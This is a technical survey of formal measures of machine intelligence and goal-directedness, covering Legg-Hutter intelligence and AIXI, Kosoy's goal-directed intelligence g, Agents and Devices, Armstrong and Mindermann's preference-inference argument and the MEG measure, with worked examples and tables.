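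One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the score's weights so that it does badly. Leike and Hutter put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other action. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A similar construction brings any computable policy, including one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

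This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the rigged machine can run any ordinary program after a prefix of about 10 bits. But when scores range from 0 to 1, those 10 bits can move an agent from the best score to the worst.

Penalising computation time does not fix this problem. The trap environment only has to store the first action and give a constant reward, which takes a few steps per cycle, so Kt and the speed priors barely penalise it. The rigged machine also runs ordinary programs with almost no slowdown, so it meets the linear-time condition for the invariance of Kt. A time penalty does obstruct the construction with the policy π, because the environment in that construction has to reproduce the entire ordinary mixture, but the simpler trap is enough to ruin the score.

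Excluding environments in which the agent's actions stop mattering, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's conditions do, is not enough either, because a trap could still vary its rewards slightly with later actions. The rewards could lie between −1 and −0.999 after the wrong first action and between 0.999 and 1 after the right one. With two possible first actions, a random agent's expected reward would still be zero. Hibbard's minimum complexity makes rigging harder, but a machine could assign programs just above the minimum to many slightly different traps.

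The remaining defences are practical. Legg and Veness expect sensible results from a simple reference machine that wasn't designed with particular agents in mind, and the AIQ results support this for one machine. They also say that very powerful agents would score highly on any machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. In the trap, such an agent would learn to avoid the fatal first action. The score would then measure how well the agent learns which environments the reference machine weights most heavily, which is still useful to measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

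### Bennett's case against program length

All the weights so far favour short programs, and some also penalise running time. Michael Timothy Bennett's *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) argues for choosing the weakest hypothesis that accounts for the data, rather than the shortest. A hypothesis is weaker if it is compatible with more of the statements possible in a given finite language, so choosing the weakest means assuming no more than the data require.

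A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, and a suitable language can make any rule short. Its weakness depends instead on what the rule allows. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no other criterion does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on some. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised correctly between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

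The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. That is possible for the finite set of tasks in his framework, but no uniform distribution exists over the infinitely many environments in Legg–Hutter intelligence. If short programs generate the tasks, favouring short programs may well be better. Weakness also still depends on a language, because the language determines which statements can be counted.

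Bennett's experiments also compare two ways of choosing a single hypothesis, whereas AIXI keeps and weights every hypothesis that fits. AIXI may therefore succeed even when the shortest hypothesis fails. On the sequences in the 2026 C-test, description length predicted quite well which items language models would fail, although Hernández-Orallo did not compare it with weakness.

### Capable agents with other goals

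Another objection is that an extremely capable agent could score poorly if it tried to minimise its reward or pursued an unrelated goal. No choice of weights answers this objection, because it concerns V rather than K. Leike and Hutter describe such a minimiser, a version of AIXI with the same beliefs. It plans just as far ahead as AIXI and is just as hard to build, but its Υ is the lowest possible.

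Legg and Hutter treat reward as a way to tell the agent what to do, as a trainer uses treats to teach an animal a trick. The reward can stand for winning at chess, solving a puzzle or almost anything else. This works for agents that want the reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate framework would separate the goal from the environment, but even then the tester would choose the goal. Vanessa Kosoy instead defines goal-directed intelligence by searching for a goal that the agent's policy serves well.

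## Intelligence as the difficulty of matching a policy

A contrived goal can make any policy look perfect, as it did for the stone earlier. For example, a policy might perform a fixed list of 1,000 random left-or-right moves, whatever it observes. This policy is optimal if the goal is to perform exactly those moves. It is also optimal for an agent that only wants to stay safe but believes any other move leads to disaster.

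Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a way to recognise agents that, unlike Legg–Hutter intelligence, does not assume a particular goal in advance. Its score, g, is the description length of the simplest policy that serves a goal as well as the agent's policy does, minus the description length of the goal and the agent's beliefs. The score is high when the goal and beliefs are simple but only a complicated policy can do as well.

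Kosoy has defined g with Kolmogorov complexity (the K version), with a complexity measure that includes computation (the time version), and with the probability that a random policy does as well (the probability version).

### Pricing the goal and the beliefs

The K version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is

g(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π. U is a computable goal that gives every infinite history a number from 0 to 1. M is a universal machine that defines the agent's beliefs. The agent expects its environment to be the output of a random program for M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both U and M.

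Some invented numbers show how the subtraction works.

| Policy | Goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Goal and beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random moves | perform exactly these moves | 1,000 bits | 1,010 bits | −10 bits |
| A stone | stay still | 10 bits | 20 bits | −10 bits |
| A skilled player | win the game | 900 bits | 300 bits | 600 bits |

A commenter objected to Kosoy that a small wrapper can turn any policy into a goal. The wrapper rewards whatever the policy's program would do, which adds only a few bits. Unwrapping any shorter description of the goal would then give an equally short description of the policy. So the policy could never be much more complex than its goal, and g could never be large.

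Kosoy replied that this is true of the wrapped goal but not of every goal. In the table, the random moves have only a wrapped goal, and the difference is about zero. The skilled player also has a wrapped goal, of perhaps 910 bits, but it has the goal of winning too, which takes far fewer bits. Since g uses the goal with the largest difference, the wrapped goal doesn't lower the player's score.

Kosoy also claims that changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant. The invariance theorem applies to each of the two complexities in the formula. If translators in both directions are 10 bits long, then K(π′) and K(U, M) each change by at most 10 bits, and g by at most 20. Legg–Hutter intelligence lacks this guarantee because it takes its weights from one fixed machine, whereas the K version searches over all machines M for the agent's beliefs. A difference of 20 bits still matters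 when g is small, but whether g is infinite doesn't depend on the reference machine.

### Why a short program can do the planning

A perfect chess player seems to need an enormous amount of knowledge. But a short program can list every possible strategy, work out how well each one does, and follow the best. It needs the rules, a model of the opponent, the goal and a search routine. The same method works whenever the beliefs ζ and the goal U are computable and the game is finite, so some optimal policy π′ satisfies

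K(π′) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c

where c is the length of the search routine. Subtracting the price of the goal and the beliefs leaves at most c. If the routine takes 500 bits, no policy can score above 500 with beliefs of this kind, however hard the game is.

A reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) had raised a similar worry about an earlier measure. The reader argued that because a program now plays provably correct checkers, playing checkers would seem to require no optimization power, just as water needs none to run downhill.

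Kosoy first concluded that the K version could not work and that the definition had to include computation. She later noticed that the Solomonoff prior avoids the collapse. This prior is a mixture of computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so a search program cannot compute which policy has the highest expected utility.

AIXI's g is infinite because no computable policy matches AIXI at a simple guessing game. In this game, an agent sees one bit at a time and earns a reward for predicting the next, with later rewards worth slightly less. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that always shows the opposite of what the policy guesses, and the Solomonoff prior gives that environment some positive weight. After enough rounds in it, an agent with this prior would be almost certain that the policy's next guesses will be wrong. Guessing the other way would then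 have a higher expected reward, so the policy is not optimal under the prior.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists an infinite g as a property of AIXI in general, but that is true only for a suitable goal and machine. On some of the rigged machines described earlier, AIXI always takes the same action because it expects any other action to lead to a trap. That policy is computable and very short. Since every policy matches itself, g can exceed a policy's complexity by at most a constant, so AIXI's g is finite on these machines.

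Computable policies can still have arbitrarily large finite g. For any n, there is a best score in the guessing game among policies with complexity below n bits. AIXI beats that score, and some longer computable policy comes close enough to AIXI to beat it too. The simplest policy that beats it has a complexity of at least n bits, and any policy that does as well as this one is at least as complex. Its g is therefore its own complexity minus the fixed amount subtracted for the game, which grows without limit as n increases. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

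A commenter proposed getting around this with a program that tries all small policies and imitates whichever performs best. Kosoy explained in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that measuring their performance requires the Solomonoff prior. The program could approximate this prior using Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. The first n bits of the constant are enough to compute which programs of up to n bits halt, but including them in the program adds about n bits to the policy's complexity.

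Goals that depend on only finitely many steps limit g even with the Solomonoff prior, because a program can store the best policy for such a goal as a finite table.

### A search that scores too low

Using the Solomonoff prior avoids a low score for AIXI, but not for every powerful planner. Another commenter considered computable approximations of AIXI with a single setting for how much computation to use. The setting could be the Ackermann function of 1,000, a number so large that no physical computer could count to it. Yet describing it takes only a short fixed program plus the number 1,000, which needs about 17 bits. For a goal U, the complexity of this planner is at most K(U) plus 17 bits plus a constant. With U as its goal, it therefore scores at most 17 bits plus a constant. The commenter argued, less rigorously, that other goals probably wouldn't raise the score much.

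Kosoy agreed that this was important and said it was why she considered the K version a toy model. A more realistic version would have to penalize computation.

### Charging for computation

In the time version, a program first builds a circuit, and the circuit then chooses the agent's actions, one turn after another, while storing some memory between turns. For a machine-learning system, building the circuit corresponds to training, and running it corresponds to using the trained system. The cost C of a policy is a weighted sum of five quantities:

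- the length of the program
- the logarithm of the circuit's size, which represents computation time per turn
- the space the circuit needs, measured by its depth or by the logarithm of its number of memory states, whichever is larger
- the logarithm of the time the program takes to build the circuit
- the space the program needs to build it

Program length has a weight of 1. The other weights can be chosen freely, and some may be zero. Times enter as logarithms for the same reason as in Levin complexity.

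A policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a goal U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here ζ₀ is a prior that gives each environment program a weight proportional to 2^−C, and D is relative entropy, which measures how far one set of beliefs is from another. Kosoy's original version had the same form, with K in place of C and the Solomonoff prior as ζ₀.

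Computable policies can now score highly because carrying out a task may take far more computation than stating it. Suppose a computer shows the agent the product of two large primes and rewards it for finding them. Multiplying numbers and checking answers is fast, so suppose the goal and the beliefs have a combined complexity of 300 bits. Suppose also that the least complex policy that does as well has a 100-bit program and a circuit of 2^400 gates. If complexity is program length plus the base-2 logarithm of circuit size, the policy has a complexity of 500 bits, which gives a g of 200. If only program length counted, the policy would be less complex than its goal and would get no credit.

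Larger penalties on computation make such policies score higher. Kosoy believes that raising the penalty never lowers g by more than a constant, so an agent that is very intelligent under a small penalty remains so under a large one. She also suggests measuring an agent by the smallest penalty at which its g becomes infinite.

With a weight of 1 on computation, however, realistic amounts of it add little. Training that takes 2^80 steps, about 10^24, adds only 80 bits. If a system learned a game by playing against itself, someone could match it by repeating its training, and the training program may be short. For such a system to have a g in the thousands, computation would need a much higher weight, and Kosoy doesn't say how to set it.

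The formula's penalty for beliefs is also too small. In the example of the list of 1,000 random moves, suppose the agent believes ζ₀ with probability one half, and otherwise expects a world that gives the full reward for exactly these moves and nothing for any others. In the formula as written, these beliefs have a relative entropy of at most one bit, however contrived that world is. Any policy that does as well has to contain the list, so its complexity is about 1,000 bits, and the list gets a g of nearly 1,000. Swapping ζ₀ and ζ in the formula raises the penalty only to about 500 bits, because relative entropy is an average and half of the agent's belief adds nothing to it.

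Kosoy's 2023 formula closes this loophole for the K version. A machine M that gives so much weight to the contrived world must contain the list, so K(U, M) is also about 1,000 bits. The time version needs a similar fix.

### Counting every policy that does as well

Both versions so far use the cheapest policy that does as well as π. The probability version uses all of them. It comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel for agents that regard themselves as part of the universe. There, the intelligence of an agent with source code G is

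g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr [ the loss of π ≤ the loss of G ]

where π is a policy drawn at random from ξ. The loss function L represents the goal, with lower values for better results, ζ is the agent's prior, and ξ is a distribution over policies. Kosoy suggests using simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, its g is 10 bits.

Kosoy's formula is close to the measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which is based on the share of possible outcomes that an agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved. An agent that achieves a result in the top millionth exerts about 20 bits of optimization power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares the achieved outcome with a default distribution over outcomes, such as the one we would expect if the agent did nothing. In Kosoy's formula, policies take the place of outcomes,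 and ξ is the default distribution.

Kosoy notes that with the goal and beliefs fixed, the time version is also essentially Yudkowsky's measure. This holds exactly only if the policy with the lowest complexity accounts for most of the probability of doing as well as the policy being measured.

The probability version takes L as given, so it applies no penalty for the goal's complexity. It therefore measures how well an agent serves a known goal, and we can't use it alone to determine which goal an agent has. For example, the policy with 1,000 random moves would score about 1,000 bits on the wrapped goal of performing its own list.

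*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds the missing price in two variants. Write Pr for the probability that a policy drawn from ξ does as well as π, given U and M. Then

g′(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of [ −log Pr − K(U, M) ]

g″(π) = log of the average of 1/Pr, with U and M drawn from a simplicity prior

Up to a constant, g′ is at most g, because the simplest policy that performs as well contributes about 2^−K to Pr on its own. Likewise, g′ is at most g″, because the average in g″ gives the best pair of U and M a weight of about 2^−K(U, M). Kosoy left open whether all three agree up to a constant.

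### A set with no simple members

The coding theorem doesn't show that they agree, because it concerns many programs that produce the same object. Here, many different policies can do equally well, and none of them has to be simple.

If a program prints n random bits by copying coin tosses, its output is usually a string whose complexity K is at least n. The set of all such n-bit strings therefore has a total probability of about 2^−K(n), even though none of them is simple. For n = 1,000, the simplest string in the set has a complexity of at least 1,000 bits, while the negative logarithm of the set's probability is only about 17 bits plus a constant.

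Such sets are unusual. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, show that a finite set with a high total probability has a simple member unless the set contains a lot of information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. In *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019), the bound for a finite set D is

min K(x) ≤ k + 2K(k) + Λ(D) + O(1)

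where k is −log P(D) rounded up, P(D) is the total probability of the set, and Λ(D) measures its information about halting. The term 2K(k) is small, so a large gap requires a large Λ(D). The incompressible strings have one because picking them out requires knowing which shorter programs halt. Epstein (2019), in *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, points out that no algorithm can generate objects that carry so much of this information.

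We can use this to tell when a goal could define such a set. If the goal, the beliefs and the score to be matched all have short computable descriptions, the set of policies that do well enough contains little information about halting, so one of its members is about as simple as the set's probability suggests. A complicated goal could add that information, but its description would be at least as long as the information it adds, and g subtracts the description's length. The Solomonoff prior is the exception, because it contains unlimited information about halting even though naming the machine that defines it takes few bits.

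In a hiding game, an opponent secretly writes down a guess of the agent's next 1,000 left-or-right moves. The agent then makes its moves without learning anything about the guess, and it wins unless the guess matches them exactly. The agent believes that a random program produced the guess.

We can build these beliefs into a universal machine M. If a program begins with 2,000 zeros, M runs the rest as an ordinary environment. Otherwise, M uses the program to produce the opponent's guess and plays the game. Any environment can still run on M, but the ordinary ones have too little weight to matter. Describing M and the goal takes a fixed number of bits, plus the bits needed to specify the number 1,000.

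An agent that plays the list x loses with probability P(x), the Solomonoff probability of x. Apart from a tiny correction, the lists that do at least as well are therefore those with a probability no higher than P(x). If x is an incompressible list of 1,000 moves, they all have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more. The K version therefore gives a fixed list of random moves a g of nearly 1,000, minus the complexity of the game. For n moves, g is at least n minus a term of order log n. Yet tossing 1,000 coins usually produces a list that does about as well, so the probability version gives only about 17 bits plus a constant, before subtracting anything for the goal.

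Random lists can't get a much higher g′ from some other goal either. For any fixed goal and beliefs, a random list has at most a one-in-a-million chance of performing in the top millionth of all lists. We could choose a goal to suit the list after seeing it, but subtracting K(U, M) cancels this advantage. Adding up the chances over all goals and machines shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2^−20, g′ exceeds the number of bits needed to describe "toss 1,000 coins" by at most 20 plus a constant. For g″, the same reasoning adds about 10 bits to this bound.

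So g does not agree with g′ or g″ up to a constant, at least for deterministic policies, the only kind that Kosoy's 2023 definition covers. If policies may toss coins during the game, a short policy does about as well as a random list, so the example no longer works.

The K version thus gives nearly 1,000 bits to a list of coin tosses and very few to an astronomically large search for the best plan. The list is good at hiding only because almost any random list is. The probability version accounts for this, which is a reason to prefer it for recognising agents.

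### Kosoy's conjectures

Kosoy conjectured that intelligence is unlikely to arise by chance. In the 2023 version, if a program reads endless random bits and produces a policy, the average g of the policies it produces is at most the program's complexity, up to a constant. The hiding game is a counterexample to the K version. A program that plays its first n random bits has complexity of order log n, but the average g of its policies is nearly n. The ranking argument proves the corresponding statement for g′, because it works for any program that turns random bits into policies.

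She also asked how closely spaced the possible values of g are, and how large g can be for a policy with n internal states. Such a policy has complexity of at most order n log n, since each transition must specify one of n states. It was unclear whether g could grow in proportion to n. Random lists settle both questions for the K version, though not in a very satisfying way. A list of n random moves needs only about n states, and its g differs from n by at most order log n. The answers for g′ would be more interesting, since random moves score so low on it.

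Another conjecture concerned whether a policy determines its goal. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two different computable goals, then near any given history, one goal can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

A commenter asked whether squaring a goal's values would be a counterexample, since this leaves the ranking of histories unchanged. Kosoy replied that it would not, because squaring changes expected values and may change which policy is best. But she accepted another objection. If the goal is changed to give a utility of 0 to everything that follows an action the policy never chooses, the policy remains optimal, although the two goals differ by more than rescaling. Kosoy called the conjecture as stated "obviously false" and suggested possible repairs.

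In another counterexample, a policy that always takes the same action is optimal for two goals that aren't locally rescaled copies of each other. This policy is very simple, so its g is far from infinite. The conjecture might still be true for policies with infinite g, and the commenter who found this counterexample had trouble constructing one with an uncomputable policy.

### Agents with halting oracles

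A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A comment on *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that counting all programs is usually better, but that K handles halting oracles, and infinite cases in general, much better. It links to Kosoy's K version and her probability version as examples.

The comment is right about those two formulas as written. The K version gives AIXI an infinite score. The probability version requires source code G, but an agent that relies on a halting oracle has no ordinary source code, so its g is undefined. Kosoy says that g cannot be infinite in the physicalist framework, and that there is no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI.

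But this limitation comes from the framework, not from counting all policies, because the variant g′ also counts them and applies to AIXI. If ξ draws only computable policies, none of them matches AIXI in the guessing game, so the probability of matching it is 0. Minus the logarithm of 0 is infinite, as in the K version.

The two versions also agree if every policy can use the oracle while the agent's beliefs stay the same. With a halting oracle, a program can calculate the Solomonoff prior to any desired precision, so a short program can search for a nearly optimal policy. This makes the first score low, as it did for computable beliefs, and g′ is low too because the short program has a high probability. Both scores can become large again only if the agent's beliefs also include environments that use the oracle, because programs with the oracle cannot calculate the new mixture.

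The two versions differ on an infinite sequence of random moves, where the K version does worse. For every n, the first n moves are good enough for a hiding game of length n, so the K version gives the sequence an infinite score. It therefore scores almost every infinite sequence of coin tosses as highly as AIXI. By contrast, g′ is finite for almost all of these sequences if the programs drawn from ξ can keep reading random bits.

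## Telling agents from other systems by their behaviour

Kosoy's g measures how hard a policy is to match. *Agents and Devices* tests more directly whether a system is an agent, by comparing an explanation of it as an agent with a goal to one as a device with a mechanism. The paper expresses this comparison as a probability. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating something as having beliefs and desires is a strategy for predicting its behaviour.

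### Two families of explanations

In this framework, a device d is a program that reads the history and gives a probability for each possible next output. A device ℓ(d) bits long has prior weight 2^−ℓ(d), and an agent's goal u has weight 2^−ℓ(u).

To predict what an agent with goal u would do, the method calculates the best action at each step. It assumes that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another at random, and it averages over all values of ε. Each family then assigns a probability to the observed behaviour:

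M_device = the sum of 2^−ℓ(d) × (probability of the behaviour under d) over all devices d

M_agent = the sum of 2^−ℓ(u) × (probability of the behaviour under u) over all goals u

Each family has a prior probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Every program contributes to these sums, so the method uses Solomonoff probability. A version based on K would count each distinct mechanism or goal once, weighted by the length of its shortest program.

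### Six paths through a gridworld

In the experiments in *Agents and Devices*, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. The device description has it react only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which allows 24 possible situations and more than 10^14 deterministic mechanisms.

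The table gives the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability each family assigns to the moves. Lower numbers are better, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the family with the lower number.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 bits | 54.1 bits | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 bits | 16.3 bits | agent |
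| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 120.5 bits | 103.9 bits | agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 29.0 bits | 65.7 bits | device |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 93.0 bits | 43.7 bits | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 bits | 207.9 bits | device |

For the direct route, the odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, but the balloon is so hard to reach that an agent is still the better explanation. Neither family explains the random moves. Simply listing 100 moves in four directions takes 200 bits.

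The results also depend on which agents and devices the test includes. The triangle that changes balloons is better explained as an agent only because the model lets agents switch goals. Without this allowance, the agent explanation grows to 132.9 bits, and the device becomes the better explanation. The four goals do not include avoiding walls, though we might describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to do so.

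These experiments don't test any complexity measure, because they give the four goals equal weight and spread the devices' prior evenly over possible reactions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method had been tested only in small gridworlds and tries a related approach in more complex environments.

### A thermostat, a lookup table and a chess program

*Agents and Devices* discusses the thermostat as a borderline case. Its mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo has a very long mechanical description, consisting mostly of numerical weights, but the goal of winning at Go is simple.

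An example with invented numbers shows how the complexity measure affects such cases. The lookup table contains 1,000 random one-bit responses, and the chess program plays perfectly by searching every continuation.

| | Goal | Mechanism | Running time of mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 20 bits | 20 bits | 4 steps |
| Random lookup table | 1,010 bits | 1,000 bits | 2^10 steps |
| Perfect chess program | 100 bits | 700 bits | 2^150 steps |

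The table's only goal is the contrived one of obeying the table. The chess mechanism takes 600 more bits to describe than its goal because the description must include the rules of chess and a search routine, which are already built into the agent family.

| | K | Kt for devices, K for goals | Kt for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | even | agent by 2 bits | about even |
| Random lookup table | device by 10 bits | even | device by about 10 bits |
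| Perfect chess program | agent by 600 bits | agent by 750 bits | agent by about 600 bits |

Applying a time penalty only to devices favours agents in every row. The last column assumes that planning takes about as long as running the mechanism, so the two time penalties nearly cancel.

Solomonoff probability mainly matters in close cases. If four equally short goals would produce the thermostat's behaviour but only one short rule would, counting them all favours the agent by 2 bits. The chess program's lead still can't exceed 600 bits, because adding the same 600-bit planner to any goal program gives a mechanism with the same behaviour.

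This limit holds however long we watch. If the reference machine had a built-in command for planning in chess, the extra length might be only 5 bits, and the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 32 to 1. The limit applies whenever a program can compute the agent's plans. A speed prior on devices weakens the limit, because it also penalises devices for the time they spend planning.

Doubling the penalty on goals, as described earlier, would offset this advantage for agents. When time is also counted for devices, the thermostat becomes a device by a margin of 18 bits and the random table by 1,010, while the chess program remains an agent by 650. These results are sensible, but the doubled penalty can also cause agents with complicated goals to be classified as devices. If the chess program's goal took 1,000 bits instead of 100, its mechanism would take 1,750 bits with time included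 and its goal would count as 2,000 after doubling, so the program would be classified as a device.

All these comparisons depend only on behaviour. An enormous table of perfect chess moves would get the same result as the search program, although the table is long and runs quickly while the search program is short and runs slowly. Under K or Kt, the best mechanical explanation of the table's behaviour is still the search program.

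A much heavier time penalty could change that. Suppose a trained network plays the same moves using 10^11 bits of weights and about as many steps per move. If we add the running time itself instead of its logarithm, and include the time agents spend planning, the total is about 2 × 10^11 for the network and more than 10^45 for the search. The network's mechanism is then the better explanation, so the chess player counts as a device.

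### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Agents and Devices* assumes that an agent's mistakes are random. People make systematic mistakes, so inferring what they want also requires inferring how their planning goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that favouring simple explanations can't separate a person's preferences from their planning errors, even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

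They describe a person as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The argument has five steps:

1. Every reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces π.
2. Three degenerate pairs are easy to construct from π. One combines a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that greedily maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second, so that the planner minimises a reward that punishes following π.
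3. These pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward gives π, and a few short operations turn π into a degenerate pair. If those operations take at most c bits, a degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing the planner and the reward of the true pair also gives π. The new pair has about the same complexity but the opposite reward.
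5. The true pair is much more complex than the simplest one, so a simplicity prior favours a degenerate pair.

Steps 3 and 4 are proved for any programming language in which the operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann state step 5 as a conjecture and support it with evidence about human judgement. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify the size of such biases in every situation. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument.

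A helper's regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Without further assumptions, the helper can't rule out that this is the person's actual reward function, so its regret could be that high.

### The same argument with time or with all programs

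Levin complexity (Kt) doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. The planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy π. The greedy planner may have to run π once for each action it considers, but with four actions this adds only 2 bits to Kt.

The repetition matters more for KT, which adds the running time itself. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid it by letting the planner read the reward function's program. If the program is just a wrapper around π, the planner runs π once and follows it. With this change, the result holds for both Kt and KT.

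The argument also works with probability summed over programs, and it doesn't need a coding theorem. The same c-bit prefix can be added to every program that computes a compatible pair. The prefix runs the planner on the reward, then builds the degenerate pair that ignores rewards. Different programs remain different, so the degenerate pair has at least 2^−c times the total probability of all compatible pairs. With K, the same reasoning compares it only with the simplest compatible pair. A similar argument works for the speed prior S_Kt if the prefix slows programs down by at most a fixed factor.

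None of these versions proves the fifth step. With c = 20, a degenerate pair could be 20 bits more complex than the true pair, and a simplicity prior would then make the true pair about a million times as probable.

### How strong the argument is

One reply is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may compute what the person wants and then plan, with all the human flaws. The true pair of planner and reward would then be complex, but so would every other way of producing the behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would need a few extra bits to hide the reward. The evidence about biases shows that the true pair is complex, but not that something simpler produces the same behaviour.

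The dispute therefore depends on whether anything in the brain corresponds to a reward and a planner. If the brain computes them separately, the boundary between them takes few bits to specify. If habits, emotions and deliberation are mixed together, the boundary is partly a judgement by whoever draws it, and may take many bits to specify.

Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics, where simplicity seems to work well. We could divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions by having no laws and writing the entire history into the initial conditions. A possible answer is that physicists mostly want predictions, which are the same under every division, whereas anyone who wants to help a person has to choose one reward function to act on.

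Neither reply deals with the reversed pair. A planner that picks the highest number is about as simple as one that picks the lowest, and observing more behaviour can't distinguish a pair from its reverse. If a prior gave every pair and its reverse exactly equal weight, their rewards would cancel and every action would have an expected reward of zero.

Assuming only that people tend to pursue what they want would rule out the reversed pair. *Agents and Devices* restricts planners differently, by assuming that all departures from the best action are random. This still allows the greedy degenerate pair, which is the same kind of wrapped goal that a commenter raised as an objection to Kosoy's g.

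Armstrong and Mindermann think people's judgements of each other often agree because people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational. Another source of evidence is the algorithm behind the behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two algorithms use different information but lead to the same action. Reading Alice's algorithm would tell us what she wants only if we knew what each part of it represents.

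### Goal-directedness without program length

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is based on how much better one can predict a system's actions from a goal than by guessing at random. MEG does not use program length.

For a goal U, they consider each level of expected utility that some policy can reach and take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies range from careless to perfect pursuit of U. MEG uses whichever of them, q, best predicts the observed policy π:

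MEG_U(π) = the highest value, over all q, of the expected sum of [ ln q(action) − ln(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the expectation is over what happens when the system follows π. For example, if cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse and the mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time, the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

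If the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of goals. A contrived goal could again make any deterministic policy look perfect, so MacDermott and colleagues let the goals refer only to chosen variables, such as the system's position, and not to its actions. They mention penalising complex goals as the alternative.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge, and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. One experiment enlarges the goal region from one square to four and scores the best policy for each size.

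| Squares in goal region | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness because more policies achieve it. The known-goal score accordingly falls at first, but it rises slightly at four goal squares. The unknown-goal score stays high because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewards only those squares is harder to achieve. The unknown-goal scores are lower bounds because the neural network trained to find the best goal may miss it. This probably explains why the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score for a single goal square.

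In another experiment, policies took random actions between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. As randomness increased, the known-goal score fell from 2.4 to nearly zero, and the unknown-goal score fell from 26.1 to about 0.1.

### What the complexity penalty contributes

Because MEG leaves out program length, it needs no reference machine, and in small environments an ordinary computer can calculate it for a known goal. It also measures how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as either an agent or a device.

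MEG compares a goal only with random behaviour, not with a simple mechanism. A thermostat that always makes the right choice gets the maximum score for its task, although its mechanism is as simple as its goal. A goal about positions may also predict the movement of a circling triangle far better than chance. *Agents and Devices* can reject such goals because a simple mechanism explains the behaviour better.

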